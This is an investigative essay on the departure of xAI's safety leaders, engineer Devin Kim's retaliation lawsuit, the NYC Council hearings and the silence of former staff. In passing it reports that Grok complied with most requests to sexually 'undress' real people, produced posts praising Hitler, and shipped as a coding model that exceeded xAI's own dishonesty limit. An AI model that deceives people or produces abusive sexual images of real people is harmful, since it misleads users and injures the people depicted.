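In early January 2026, Gold named the three leaders in CNN's *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*. They were Vincent Stark, the head of product safety; Mu, who led the safety team for post-training and reasoning; and Alex Chen, who led post-training work on Grok's personality and behaviour. All three had announced their exits on X. Siddiqui and colleagues reported, without giving names, that three of the senior leaders responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour had announced in early December that they were leaving. The roles match, so these are almost certainly the same people.

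Gold counted all three as safety staff, but only Mu's job was close to catastrophic-risk safety. Stark worked on product safety, and Chen shaped how Grok came across to users, which other companies might treat as product development. xAI lost the heads of three related areas at about the same time, but under a strict definition of safety, the loss was Mu, who led the team of two or three and left in December.

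Mu's farewell is the only one of the three that anyone quotes. *Half of xAI's Co-Founders Are Gone. The Safety Team Went With Them*, by the pseudonymous blogger Moth, quotes him as writing that it had been "my great privilege to lead the safety team". He listed the team's milestones as xAI's first official risk management framework, its first model cards and its first rounds of safety training. Moth is a weak source and dates the post to the week in February 2026 when Wu and Ba left, a month after CNN reported Mu's exit, but the list matches what xAI published in August 2025. CNN and the Post quoted nothing from Stark or Chen and gave no reasons for any of the three departures.

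Mu sounded proud of the work and did not complain about the company, though he may have had cause to. Six days after xAI published the framework, it released Grok Code Fast 1 in breach of the limit on dishonesty. Drew reported the breach that autumn in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. A team leader could easily resent the company overriding his first official rule within a week. But Mu could equally have agreed that a coding model deserved an exception, and he counted the framework among his achievements.

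Gold connected the exits to Musk only by their timing. A source with knowledge of the situation at xAI told her that Musk, at a meeting with staff from several teams, "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok Imagine. Gold added that the three announced their departures around the time of that meeting. She did not make clear whether any of them attended or whether the meeting came before their announcements.

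The three cannot have resigned over the flood of sexual images on X, because it began in late December, after their announcements. But a person who worked with Grok's image generator told the Post that requests to "undress" someone had been common since spring 2025, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. Anyone responsible for product safety that autumn would probably have known about this.

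The three people who left so close together probably did so for connected reasons. At the 44% turnover reported for Tesla executives who answered to Musk, if that is a yearly rate, one person would have about a 5% chance of leaving in a particular month. The chance of three people independently leaving in that month would be roughly one in 10,000. A dispute over safety could connect the exits, but colleagues also leave together because of a shared manager, a reorganisation or a joint plan for something new.

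### What former employees told reporters

Siddiqui and colleagues interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, as well as people familiar with Musk's thinking. The former employees said xAI had deliberately loosened its limits on sexual content to attract users. Three people said xAI had at first told several teams to skip sexual material when reviewing data, so that Grok would not learn to produce it. Two said this had changed by the summer of 2025. Musk was often at the office after leaving his government role that May, and he promoted a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to the chatbot.

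Two of the Post's sources said X's safety staff had repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. The reporters concluded that xAI had ignored internal warnings about the legal and ethical risks.

The harshest descriptions came from two former xAI employees who spoke anonymously to The Verge (Field, 2026, *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?*). The first, who called safety a "dead org" at xAI, thought many staff had become disillusioned with the company's sexual content and its disregard for safety. He said that little review of the models remained beyond basic filters for things like child sexual abuse material. The second claimed there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk was trying to make Grok "more unhinged" because he equated safety with censorship. He added that engineers put changes straight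 into the live product and that for a long time no human reviewed them.

| Account | Unnamed sources | Main claim about safety | Answer from xAI or Musk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold, CNN, January 2026 | At least two, one with knowledge of xAI and one with knowledge of X | Musk resisted restrictions on Grok, and staff repeatedly raised concerns | An automated email reading "Legacy Media Lies" |
| Siddiqui and colleagues, Washington Post, February 2026 | More than half a dozen former employees, and others; two people for the team's size | The safety team was tiny, and xAI ignored warnings about sexual images | None |
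| Field, The Verge, February 2026 | Two former employees | Safety work had almost stopped | Musk replied on X after the quotations spread |

Taken literally, "zero safety" is wrong, because by February 2026 xAI had published several model cards that reported test results and safeguards. It also conflicts with Mu's account of several rounds of safety training before December 2025. The second source named the image model and the chatbot, so he may have meant that nobody was stopping Grok from producing offensive or sexual material.

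The first source told Field that Grok's turn towards sexual content was partly due to the safety team "being let go", in her paraphrase. That wording suggests dismissals, whereas CNN reported that the three leaders had announced their own exits. If xAI pushed them out, their departures are evidence of the company's priorities but not of their own objections. The timing also counts against his explanation. The Post's sources date the change in xAI's approach to sexual content to the spring and summer of 2025, so the loss of the three leaders in December could have made it worse but could not have started it.

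### Musk's reply

After the article appeared, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, posted quotations from it on X, and Musk replied. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* reproduces the exchange. Musk wrote that at xAI "everyone's job is safety" and that this was "not some fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders". He argued that Tesla and SpaceX also had no safety teams but made the safest car and the safest rocket.

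Mowshowitz answered that Tesla has an environmental, health and safety team and that SpaceX has staff for flight safety and mission assurance. He agreed that every engineer should take responsibility for safety, but thought a company still needs people whose main job it is, just as it does for security or quality. He also noted that Musk had not addressed the claim that engineers put changes straight into the live product. Musk also did not say that xAI still had a safety team.

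Musk had a point about powerless departments. According to the Post, X's safety staff gave repeated warnings that managers did not act on. But Musk controlled both X and xAI and could have given their safety staff the power to stop a release.

### How much weight the accounts can bear

The three outlets broadly agree, but they may have shared sources. People who have just left a company may also hold grudges, and Field's two sources complained as much about xAI copying its competitors as about safety. But the Post had interviews and documents, including a waiver that warned staff they would have to work with sexual and violent material, and its sources had seen the work themselves. The Future of Life Institute later found no sign of a meaningful safety team either, and Musk's reply did not contradict that.

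The outlets' interviews are good evidence that many insiders thought xAI neglected safety, particularly product safety. They are much weaker evidence of why Stark, Mu and Chen left, because none of the outlets identified a source as a member of the AI safety team.

Kim also alleges in his complaint that "most of the safety team left xAI" after his dismissal in September 2025. He gives no names, dates or reasons, though in the preceding sentence he accuses Ba of continued hostility to safety. In a team of two or three people, "most" could mean two. Mu was probably one of them, so Kim may be describing the exits that CNN had already reported. Kim is seeking damages and so has an interest in the claim, but he knew the team, and xAI could easily disprove the claim if it were false.

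Kim says that Ba blocked safety work and that Musk expected proper testing, while the second source in Field's Verge article blamed Musk. Both accounts could be right if Musk wanted tests for legal and catastrophic risks but disliked limits on sexual or offensive content. Gold's source said Musk was unhappy about "over-censoring", which fits that explanation.

The December exits came before the general exodus from xAI, so the exodus does not explain them. Wayt's *The SpaceXAI Exodus* counts more than 50 departures, all after SpaceX bought the company in February 2026. When Stark, Mu and Chen announced they were leaving, eight of the eleven co-founders were still there. This makes a cause specific to their work more likely. The best candidate on record is the clash over restrictions on Grok's images, but the evidence for it is one anonymous source and a coincidence of dates.

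### Whether xAI rebuilt the team

xAI hired for safety work in 2026, but there is little evidence that it rebuilt a team for catastrophic risks. After the image scandal it tried to recruit more people to the AI safety team, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. One advertised post was for an engineer to build models that detect abuse, spam and threats to child safety. Another was for a manager to handle law enforcement requests.

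A later copy of an undated xAI advertisement, *Manager, Safety Operations*, describes a job leading staff who act on content that breaks the terms of service, process appeals and label data. xAI mentioned "minimizing existential risks" in the advertisement, but most of the listed duties are content moderation. These jobs matter for product safety, where Grok's worst public failures occurred, but they would not replace researchers who test whether a model can help build a weapon or can deceive its developers.

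Field pointed out that the organisation chart Musk shared in February showed no safety team. xAI says on its website's *Trust & Safety* page that it actively hires safety researchers, but it doesn't give the team's size or name its head.

Some people at xAI or working for it continued to do safety work. The company reissued its framework within weeks of the three announcements, and its April 2026 system card was more thorough than its first. In the framework that took effect on 30 June, xAI promised to fully assess the systemic risks of its most advanced models at least once a year. Engineers, lawyers and outside evaluators could have done much of this without a dedicated team. Pan may also have stayed, since his undated personal page describes him as working on safety at xAI. It is unclear who, if anyone, succeeded Mu.

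## Devin Kim's dismissal, lawsuit and testimony

Devin Kim, an engineer who worked on xAI's AI safety team in the summer of 2025, has given the most detailed account by a named insider of how the company treated safety. xAI dismissed him on 15 September 2025, and on 9 June 2026 he sued the company and its owner, SpaceX, in the Superior Court of Santa Clara County, California (case 26CV495445). The complaint gives only his side, and its claims about conversations inside xAI are allegations he would have to prove at trial.

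### From data tools to the safety team

Kim emigrated from Korea at age four, studied computer science at the University of Virginia and worked at Amazon. He then joined Scale AI, which produces training data for AI developers. According to his lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, he led a project there that helped OpenAI train systems to detect violent and pornographic material. He applied to xAI because he believed that Musk, who had warned about AI for years, would take its dangers seriously. Before accepting the job, he asked to speak with Guodong Zhang, a co-founder, and Hendrycks, the outside safety adviser, about how the company handled risk.

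Kim started in April 2024, when xAI had about thirty employees, and reported directly to Musk. He says he lived in the office for the first four months. At first he worked mostly on internal tools. He built Starfleet Academy, a platform that thousands of workers eventually used to collect training data and assess models. He later led the creation of Nebula, which let researchers inspect a model's behaviour and analyse their experiments. In December 2024 xAI promoted him to lead its research tools, and Ba became his supervisor. He moved full-time to the safety team in July 2025, after the "MechaHitler" posts.

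Kim therefore knew how xAI collected its data and tested its models. His promotion suggests that xAI thought well of him at the end of 2024. But he was on the safety team only briefly.

### What Kim says he reported

Kim says that he raised safety problems for nine months, and that he took them to his supervisor, the legal department and eventually Musk.

| When | What Kim says he raised | With whom |
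|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Too few resources and too little support for safety, after xAI released an image-generation model | Hendrycks and Ba |
| January 2025 | The risk that Grok could give usable help with bombs or biological weapons | Hendrycks, and also Ba |
| From June 2025 | Signs of bias in Grok | Ba |
| July 2025 | The need for stronger tests of biological risk, and for training Grok to refuse dangerous questions | Keiran Paster, who led a research team |
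| August 2025 | A written report on discrimination in the model | The legal department and Ba; he also told Zhang and Alex Pan of the findings |
| August and September 2025 | Presentations of the same findings | Hendrycks, the safety team and Lily Lim, then head of legal; later Musk |

Kim asked in July for "stronger" biological tests, so he probably knew of weaker ones. This slightly favours Hendrycks in his dispute with Marks that month over whether xAI had tested Grok 4 at all. It is weak evidence, because Kim's lawyers chose the wording almost a year later. The filters on weapons requests that xAI described in August were close to what Kim wanted, though he may not have influenced the decision.

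In June 2025, Kim and Hendrycks began the bias project, a study of Grok's political leanings and whether it treated racial groups differently. Kim sought Paster's support first because he thought the subject was sensitive at xAI. He alleges that Grok systematically discriminated against certain groups because of how the company had trained it. He does not name the groups in the complaint or give any test results, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the alleged bias was.

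It is also unclear whether Musk would have disliked these findings. He had complained for years that chatbots were too "woke", and a study of political bias could have supported his complaint as easily as it embarrassed him. That may be one reason he was willing to hear Kim's results.

The bias project matters more to the dismissal than the warnings about weapons, which have attracted more attention, because Kim was presenting the project that August and September. Discrimination by a chatbot is mainly a product-safety problem. Kim says he was also collecting data on catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, but he does not claim that Ba dismissed him over a particular weapons test.

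### The allegations against Jimmy Ba

The press described Ba as the head of research and safety at xAI, while Kim calls him "a vocal opponent of AI safety". If both descriptions are accurate, the man responsible for the company's safety work did not believe in it, and Kim's complaints were partly criticisms of his own supervisor's work.

Kim says that around the fall of 2024, Ba told him that "AI will kill us all anyway" and that he simply wanted to build a superintelligence as fast as possible. When Kim, Hendrycks and others warned of flaws in Grok and asked for more safeguards, Ba allegedly answered, "AI safety is useless." Kim says he raised the danger at least once that Grok could help someone develop anthrax, and that Ba indicated this did not concern him. Kim also says that in July 2025 Ba resisted adding guardrails to Grok 4 before its release.

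The "useless" remark should be the easiest of these to check, because Kim says Hendrycks and others also took part in those discussions. The remark about AI killing everyone is harder to interpret, because AI researchers sometimes joke darkly about extinction and Ba might have meant it that way. Ba's enthusiasm for self-improving AI when he left in February 2026 fits the ambition Kim describes, but someone can want to build powerful AI quickly and still support testing it.

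Kim alleges that in about August 2025, during the release of the coding model "Grok Code 1", Ba tried to get around the European Union's safety rules by misrepresenting aspects of the model to avoid legally required tests. Ba allegedly indicated that he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed poorly. Kim says Musk eventually had to intervene.

The model is almost certainly Grok Code Fast 1, which xAI released that month even though it exceeded the company's own limit on dishonesty. The release is consistent with Kim's account of Ba's priorities but does not confirm the part about Europe. Kim does not say what Ba misrepresented, to whom, or how Musk responded. If Musk intervened, he did not prevent the release.

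Kim also disputes xAI's explanation that the "MechaHitler" posts appeared because an update had accidentally restored old instructions. He blames "clumsy and inappropriate instructions" that the company had written to overcome what it saw as bias in the Grok 4 models. He says he had warned Ba that Grok discriminated against some racial groups, and that Musk wanted models that rejected anything he considered "woke". According to Kim, xAI changed the model's instructions instead of addressing the bias in its training, and Grok then began to praise Hitler.

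The two accounts agree that instructions set off the posts but differ over whether their content was an accident. Kim's version has some support, since xAI deleted its instruction about politically incorrect claims on the day of the posts and Musk later blamed the underlying model. But Grok 4 did not become public until the day after the posts, so it is less clear that instructions written for Grok 4 were responsible. Kim does not say who wrote the instructions or how he learned their purpose.

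### 12 to 15 September 2025

On Friday 12 September Kim gave Musk an update on the safety project. Kim says Musk questioned whether Ba understood how xAI evaluated its models. Musk allegedly told Kim that he had asked Ba to name a single rubric, a scoring guide for grading a model's answers, and that Ba could not.

Kim and Hendrycks were preparing to demonstrate the project to xAI's leaders in the week of Monday 15 September.

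Kim says that on Monday evening Ba came to his desk and took him to an interview room. Ba told him that the safety project was "not working out" and that he and xAI should "go our separate ways". Kim objected and phoned Hendrycks, who said there was no basis for dismissing him. Ba had Kim end the call, told him he was fired and left the room. A human resources representative took his laptop and escorted him out, and he lost access to the company's systems.

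Later that night Hendrycks called Kim back and said that he had argued with Ba again and that Ba had repeatedly changed his reason for the dismissal. Kim also messaged Musk asking to return to continue his safety work. Musk did not respond.

Several people could confirm or contradict parts of this story, including Hendrycks, the human resources representative and Musk. Kim's strongest evidence may be the written report he sent to the legal department in August, because xAI should still have a dated copy. Kim says in the complaint that Ba made "a series of false accusations" in the meeting and then withdrew them, but he does not say what they were. If xAI defends the dismissal on grounds of conduct or performance, a jury may first hear those accusations from the company. Changing explanations often help a dismissed worker because they suggest that the employer is hiding its real reason, but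 a manager who handles a dismissal badly may also contradict himself.

Kim says Ba wanted to silence him before the presentation. But by that Monday, Ba, Lim, the legal department and Musk already knew his findings, so dismissing him could not have kept them secret. Ba might still have wanted to stop the demonstration or to punish Kim for taking the matter to Musk. Punishment would fit the timing well, because Kim had spoken to Musk only three days earlier, but Kim does not allege that Ba knew what Musk had said about him.

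xAI might also point to the cuts it was making. Its layoff of about 500 data annotators, who relied on Kim's Starfleet platform, came on the same Friday. A company that was shrinking this part of its business might have had less need for the engineer who built its tools. This would be a weak defence if Kim's account is accurate, because he had already moved to the safety team and Ba gave the failure of the safety project as the reason.

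### The legal claims

Kim makes five claims:

- **Retaliation for whistleblowing**, under section 1102.5(b) of California's Labor Code.
- **Retaliation under section 98.6(a)** of the same code, which his lawyers say protects the same reports.
- **Wrongful discharge in violation of public policy**, because California wants workers to be able to report suspected crimes and other violations.
- **Unfair competition**, because dismissing him unlawfully was an unlawful business practice that also hurt competitors who obey the law.
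- **Breach of the covenant of good faith and fair dealing**, an unwritten duty in every contract, because xAI dismissed him partly to stop his equity from vesting, or becoming his to keep.

Kim wants compensation for lost pay and emotional distress, punitive damages, his legal fees and a declaration that xAI's practices were unlawful. He has asked for a jury trial.

To win on retaliation, Kim has to show that he reported information he had reasonable cause to believe revealed a violation. He does not have to prove that Grok was dangerous or that xAI broke the law. Under section 1102.6 of the Labor Code, he must also show that his reports more likely than not contributed to his dismissal, though they need not be the only reason for it. xAI would then have to prove, by the more demanding standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate reasons.

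Kim reported his concerns inside the company and did not go to a regulator. A law firm's post about the case, *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, suggests that a ruling in his favour could strengthen protection for California workers who report internally. His reports to Ba, Lim and Musk should count for more than those to Hendrycks, an outside adviser to xAI with no power to correct a violation.

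Kim may find it harder to show that his warnings were about violations of law, because telling a manager that a product is dangerous does not necessarily mean reporting anything illegal. His lawyers cite a federal statute on weapons information and argue that Grok would be giving such information to users who xAI knew, or had reason to know, intended violence. They do not identify any such user. They also cite a California provision under which nobody "should be discriminated against" in the design or use of AI. Finally, they cite laws against misleading consumers, since Kim believed xAI was wrongly presenting Grok as safe and unbiased.

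xAI could answer that the California provision states a goal and imposes no duty on private companies, and that Kim's warnings in early 2025 were about what Grok might do in future. Kim needs only a reasonable belief, so he could lose the argument about what these laws mean and still win the case. The report he sent to the legal department helps him here, because an employee who writes to the company's lawyers about discrimination is plainly raising a legal problem as well as a technical one. The allegation about European testing, if he complained about it at the time, would be more useful still. He does not say that he did.

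Kim sued xAI because it had employed him and SpaceX because it took over xAI's liabilities. Ba is not a defendant. The companies did not immediately respond to TechCrunch's requests for comment when Kim filed the suit, according to AI Directory.

### What complicates Kim's account

Kim wanted to stay at xAI. By his own account, he had heard Ba dismiss AI safety for most of a year. He had also seen Grok praise Hitler, and he responded to both by moving to the safety team. After Ba fired him, he asked Musk for his job back. His case is evidence that xAI may have pushed out someone who pressed for safety, but not much evidence about whether others resigned for that reason. It also shows that someone could think the company was neglecting safety and still see more use in working there than in leaving.

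Kim's portrayal of Musk is also difficult to reconcile with some of his other allegations. The Star's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026) reported his claim that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba flouted those instructions. But Kim also says Musk's wish for a less "woke" Grok led to the instructions that produced "MechaHitler". Musk could overrule Ba, as he allegedly did over the coding model, yet he left Ba in charge of the work and ignored Kim's request to return.

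Kim may honestly believe that Ba was the obstacle, since Musk had listened to Kim's results and Ba had fired him. Portraying Musk as a supporter of safety may also be tactical, because it gives Musk less reason to contradict the complaint, and he is one of the few people who can confirm what they discussed on 12 September. Kim does not need to blame Musk to win, because an employer is generally responsible when a supervisor unlawfully fires someone.

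Kim has a financial interest in the outcome. He lost unvested equity five months before SpaceX bought xAI. He filed the complaint three days before SpaceX's shares began trading, and his lawyers mentioned the coming share sale in it. A lawsuit at that moment was certain to attract publicity and put pressure on SpaceX to settle. Most people who sue a former employer want money, so his interest is a reason to look for supporting evidence, not to disbelieve him. His equity claim also raises a second possible motive for the dismissal, which is that xAI wanted to avoid giving him stock. If a jury decided that this was the main reason, he could win the contract claim without showing that safety had much to do with his firing.

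Kim's present job ties him closely to Hendrycks, his most important witness. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) describes Kim as the head of a think tank focused on AI safety, and *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) identifies him as president of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks was director of that centre when he became xAI's adviser. xAI's lawyers could argue that the two men are allies with a shared interest in warning the public about AI.

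xAI would still find it awkward to dismiss Hendrycks as a hostile witness, because he had no financial stake in the company and had publicly defended its testing against Marks. By Kim's account, Hendrycks was arguing with Ba for stronger safeguards inside the company around the same time. His defense and Kim's account are compatible, since a company may run some tests and still do less than its adviser recommends.

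Kim's lawyers also overstate how far later events proved him right. They call his concerns "remarkably prescient" because Grok later produced sexual images of real people and of children, but the warnings they describe in detail are about weapons and discrimination. His closest warning came in December 2024, just after xAI released an image model, when he complained that safety had too few resources. That concern was reasonable, but it did not predict the images Grok produced a year later.

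### The New York City Council hearings

Kim repeated parts of his account under public questioning in October 2026. The New York City Council was examining whether risks from AI called for new local laws, and it invited the largest American developers to a hearing on 5 October. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta agreed to appear under oath (Stan, 2026, *'These firms owe it to the public'*). On 28 September the council subpoenaed Musk and xAI to testify, the first time its speaker, Julie Menin, had used this power (Tissera, 2026, *The City Council has subpoenaed Elon Musk’s SpaceXAI*).

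The order allowed Musk to send a representative, but nobody from xAI or SpaceX came. Menin called this a "direct violation of the subpoena" and said the council would go to court. SpaceX then agreed to testify on 16 October, according to CNBC reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026). SpaceX did not respond to CNBC's request for comment.

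At the second hearing, Kim told the council that only three of the company's 200 technical employees had worked on AI safety training while he was there, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. The Washington Post had published a similar figure, two or three people, in February. The two figures may not be independent, because the Post did not name its sources and Kim could have been one of them.

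Kang relied on a report by the New York broadcaster PIX11 for the rest of Kim's testimony. Kim said he had built systems that xAI used to train Grok and had warned that the chatbot could help people make bombs and biological weapons. He repeated the remarks he attributes to his boss and said the company fired him just before he was due to present safety problems to its leaders.

He also said that xAI had pressured him to bypass safety features, which goes further than the complaint. In one sentence of the complaint, his lawyers mention his "refusal to participate in violations", but they describe no occasion on which anyone asked him to take part in one. The new claim would strengthen his case considerably if he can give a date and a name. As reported, it is only a general statement, and its meaning may have changed as Kang's article passed through Korean and back into English.

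Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a senior manager who handles government relations, testified for the company. She said under oath that she did not know about Kim's dismissal or his allegations. Menin told reporters afterwards that she believed Castillo Madrid was lying, Kang wrote.

A manager in government relations might well know nothing about one engineer's dismissal a year earlier. Her not having heard of the lawsuit is more surprising, because her employer was a defendant, the press had covered the case in June, and Kim was testifying at the same hearing. Still, Menin's accusation is a belief about what the witness knew, and proving perjury would require evidence that she knew more than she said. The witness's answer does little to help or hurt Kim's case, because she neither disputed his account nor gave a reason for his dismissal.

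Menin also told Castillo Madrid that she had used Grok to make a sexualised image of herself within seconds, and asked how that was possible if the company had strict controls. Castillo Madrid replied that the safety team could look into that case, according to The Riverdale Press' *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions,’ De La Rosa on SpaceXAI* (2026). The exchange supports the wider criticism of Grok's image safeguards, which regulators had already been examining for nine months, but it does not corroborate what Kim says about Ba, who had left the company in February.

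Menin called the company's testimony "simply unacceptable" and said self-regulation was not enough. ABC Color's *Concejo de Nueva York califica de “poco creíbles” las respuestas de SpaceX* (2026) reported that she also found its answers hardly credible. Carmen De La Rosa, who chairs the council's technology committee, said AI companies had been unable to answer basic questions about subjects such as guardrails and whistleblower protections. Her complaint was about the industry, not only xAI.

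Menin has introduced a bill, Introduction 2605, that would give whistleblowers a share of the fines and penalties that authorities recover from AI companies that break the law. Kim's lawsuit over the loss of his job relies on existing law instead. The technology committee said it would send follow-up letters and pursue further legislation.

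## Why leavers' silence is hard to read

Hardly anyone who left xAI has publicly criticised its safety practices, and people draw opposite conclusions from that. The Decoder (2026) took Tony Wu's warm goodbye to mean that the scandal over sexual images probably hadn't driven him out, and noted that Babuschkin's exit had followed several controversies over Grok. But Babuschkin's farewell was at least as warm as Wu's, so if warmth suggests that scandal didn't cause Wu's exit, it should suggest the same about Babuschkin's.

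A friendly farewell is strong evidence against a safety motive only if people who leave over safety usually write something less friendly. In an invented example, a reader starts with a 30% suspicion that safety drove an exit, and nine in ten people who leave for other reasons write a friendly post. If one in ten people who leave over safety also write one, a friendly post should cut the suspicion to about 5%. If six in ten do, the suspicion should fall only to about 22%. The dispute is therefore mostly about how many people with a safety grievance would keep it to themselves.

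Some people who leave AI companies do speak publicly about safety. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in a thread on X that explained his safety concerns. Two days later his post had more than 100 million views, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026). Anthropic had publicly given up non-disparagement clauses, or promises not to criticise a former employer, in its severance agreements, a decision the Future of Life Institute dates to July 2024. Whether xAI's leavers were as free to speak depends partly on what they had signed and what they stood to lose.

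### Confidentiality and lawsuits

Benjamin De Kraker, who worked on xAI's human data team, left in February 2025 after a dispute over a post on X. He had ranked AI models by coding ability and put Grok 3, which xAI had not yet released, below several OpenAI models, marking it "expected, tbd". By his account, xAI told him to delete the post or lose his job, because even writing "Grok 3 (TBD)" revealed confidential information. He resigned rather than delete it. In his resignation post, which Windows Central's *Elon Musk says it's "weird"* (2025) reproduced, he pointed out that xAI and Musk had both already talked about Grok 3 in public, and Musk replied, "That's weird."

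De Kraker suspected that xAI's real complaint was that he had not ranked Grok 3 higher, and Al-Sibai agreed in *Elon Musk's AI Company Just Sacked an Engineer for Posting*. The dispute was not about safety, and neither article includes xAI's side. If De Kraker's account is right, xAI took a very broad view of what its staff had to keep secret, and other employees could have learned from his case to be careful.

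His case also shows that a leaver could complain in public. He called the company's conduct "very disappointing" while saying he still hoped it would win. But he declined to describe a feature he had worked on, because that would be actual confidential information. Anyone explaining that xAI had skipped a test or ignored a bad result would have to reveal similar information. A vague complaint would be safer to make but easier for the company to dismiss.

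xAI has also taken a former employee to court. On 28 August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, accusing him of stealing trade secrets about Grok to take to OpenAI. Bloomberg's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reported the company's claim that Li had admitted the theft in writing, with a criminal lawyer present. xAI sued OpenAI itself the next month. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that second suit, and after xAI amended it she dismissed it again. She wrote that xAI's theory could make employers liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*.

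xAI accused Li of copying files, not of criticising the company, so his case is no precedent for suing a safety critic. It may still have made others cautious. Babuschkin could not have had it in mind, because he left two weeks before xAI filed the suit. The three safety leaders who announced their exits that December probably knew about it.

No xAI exit agreement has become public, so it is unclear whether the company asks leavers to sign a non-disparagement clause or what it could do to someone who broke one. Another AI company, OpenAI, has used such a clause. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported, in a passage that Willison (2024) reproduced, that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. She wrote that anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity. A copy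 of an OpenAI exit agreement says that an employee kept equity only if the agreement covered it and remained in force. OpenAI later told former staff that it would not enforce these terms.

Meta has gone further and enforced a non-disparagement agreement. According to the Future of Life Institute, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director there who wrote a critical memoir, faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. These examples prove nothing about xAI, but they show that former employees can face financial penalties for speaking, which outsiders learn about only if someone leaks the contract.

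### Shares in SpaceX

Stock gives leavers another reason for caution, but departing employees normally lose unvested shares, so vesting is mainly a reason to stay and matters less to what people say after leaving. In April 2026 SpaceX brought a vesting date forward from May to calm employees who worried about how much stock they could sell once the company was public, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Moves Up Vesting Schedule for Employee Shares Before IPO* (2026). All of xAI's co-founders had left by then, so any who held shares due to vest on that date would probably have lost them, although SpaceX has not published the terms of their grants.

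Shares that had vested were still hard to sell. Companies usually impose a lock-up, a period after a stock market listing when insiders may not sell, and SpaceX staggered its own. BNN Bloomberg's *SpaceX to allow early share resale before usual six-month lock-up* (2026) described blocks of 7% becoming sellable at five points between 70 and 135 days after the listing, another 28% after an earnings report, and the rest at 180 days. Counting from 12 June, the 180th day is 9 December 2026. The New York Times' *SpaceX's bumpy ride on the stock market may get bumpier*, published in August, described a longer schedule of about ten months. It also reported that former employees were watching the share price closely.

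A lock-up stops people from selling their shares, but it does not let a company take those shares away if they criticise it. It discourages criticism only indirectly, since holders would lose money if a scandal lowered the price before they could sell. This is a weak reason for silence on its own, because one researcher's complaint would be unlikely to move the price of a company worth more than a trillion dollars by much. A clause that let SpaceX cancel or buy back a critic's shares would be a much stronger reason, but nobody has published such a clause.

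Before the listing, staff who wanted cash for their shares depended on xAI's cooperation. xAI arranged for Li to sell $4.7 million of stock on 23 July 2025 and another $2.2 million two days later. xAI said in its complaint against him that it helped with the second sale because it valued his work and "wanted to retain him", according to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology*. An employee who hoped for the same treatment had a reason to stay on good terms with management. It is not known whether other staff sold shares in the same way.

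### What the law protects

California's protections for workers who report wrongdoing long predate laws written for AI companies. Section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, the main basis of Devin Kim's lawsuit, bars employers from punishing an employee for reporting a suspected violation of law to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct it. It also protects an employee whose employer only believes they may make such a report, and Kim's lawyers make this argument as a fallback. Employers may not use confidentiality rules to stop staff from taking such information to the government.

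The section does not mention reporters or the public. An engineer would have a clear claim to protection for telling the state's attorney general that xAI had broken the law, but a much weaker one for writing the same thing in a farewell post, which might also breach a confidentiality agreement. The law therefore encourages people to report in ways that outsiders never see. Some of xAI's leavers may have gone to a regulator and then posted a friendly farewell message.

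California added rules for AI in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, a developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who tells the authorities that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and give monthly updates to anyone who raises one.

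The act defines a covered employee as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. At xAI, that would plainly include Norman Mu's AI safety team. It might not include the staff who dealt with Grok's personality or with sexual images, and most of their concerns would fall outside the act's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers only mass-scale harm.

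The new law also came too late for most of the people whose reasons matter here. xAI dismissed Kim more than three months before it took effect, and Mu, Vincent Stark and Alex Chen announced their exits a few weeks before it did. Jimmy Ba, who left in February 2026, was the only named leaver formally responsible for safety while the law was in force, and Kim accuses him of blocking safety work.

### xAI's whistleblowing policy

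xAI has told the Future of Life Institute that it has a whistleblowing policy but does not publish it. Asked why in the institute's mid-2025 survey, it answered that the policy "only applies to xAI employees" (Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025)). It again described the policy as non-public in the answers that Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) records from later that year. OpenAI and Anthropic publish theirs.

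xAI's policy scored 1.0 out of 10 for quality in the institute's July 2026 index, compared with 5.7 for Anthropic, 5.6 for Google, 5.4 for OpenAI and 4.7 for Meta. It did well on a few items, with 10 for protecting people who report in good faith and 9 for offering several ways to report. It scored zero for anonymous reporting, for exceptions to non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements, and for every item specific to AI safety, such as protecting staff who report a breach of the company's own framework.

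The institute gave zero wherever it had no information, so these zeros are better evidence of secrecy than of bad rules. xAI had not answered the 2026 survey, so the score relied on its answers from late 2025. xAI may have set up an anonymous channel since then, because SB 53 requires one. A zero for non-disparagement exceptions also does not show that xAI uses non-disparagement agreements. Secrecy still matters to someone deciding whether to speak, who may want a lawyer or a former colleague to check what the policy promises.

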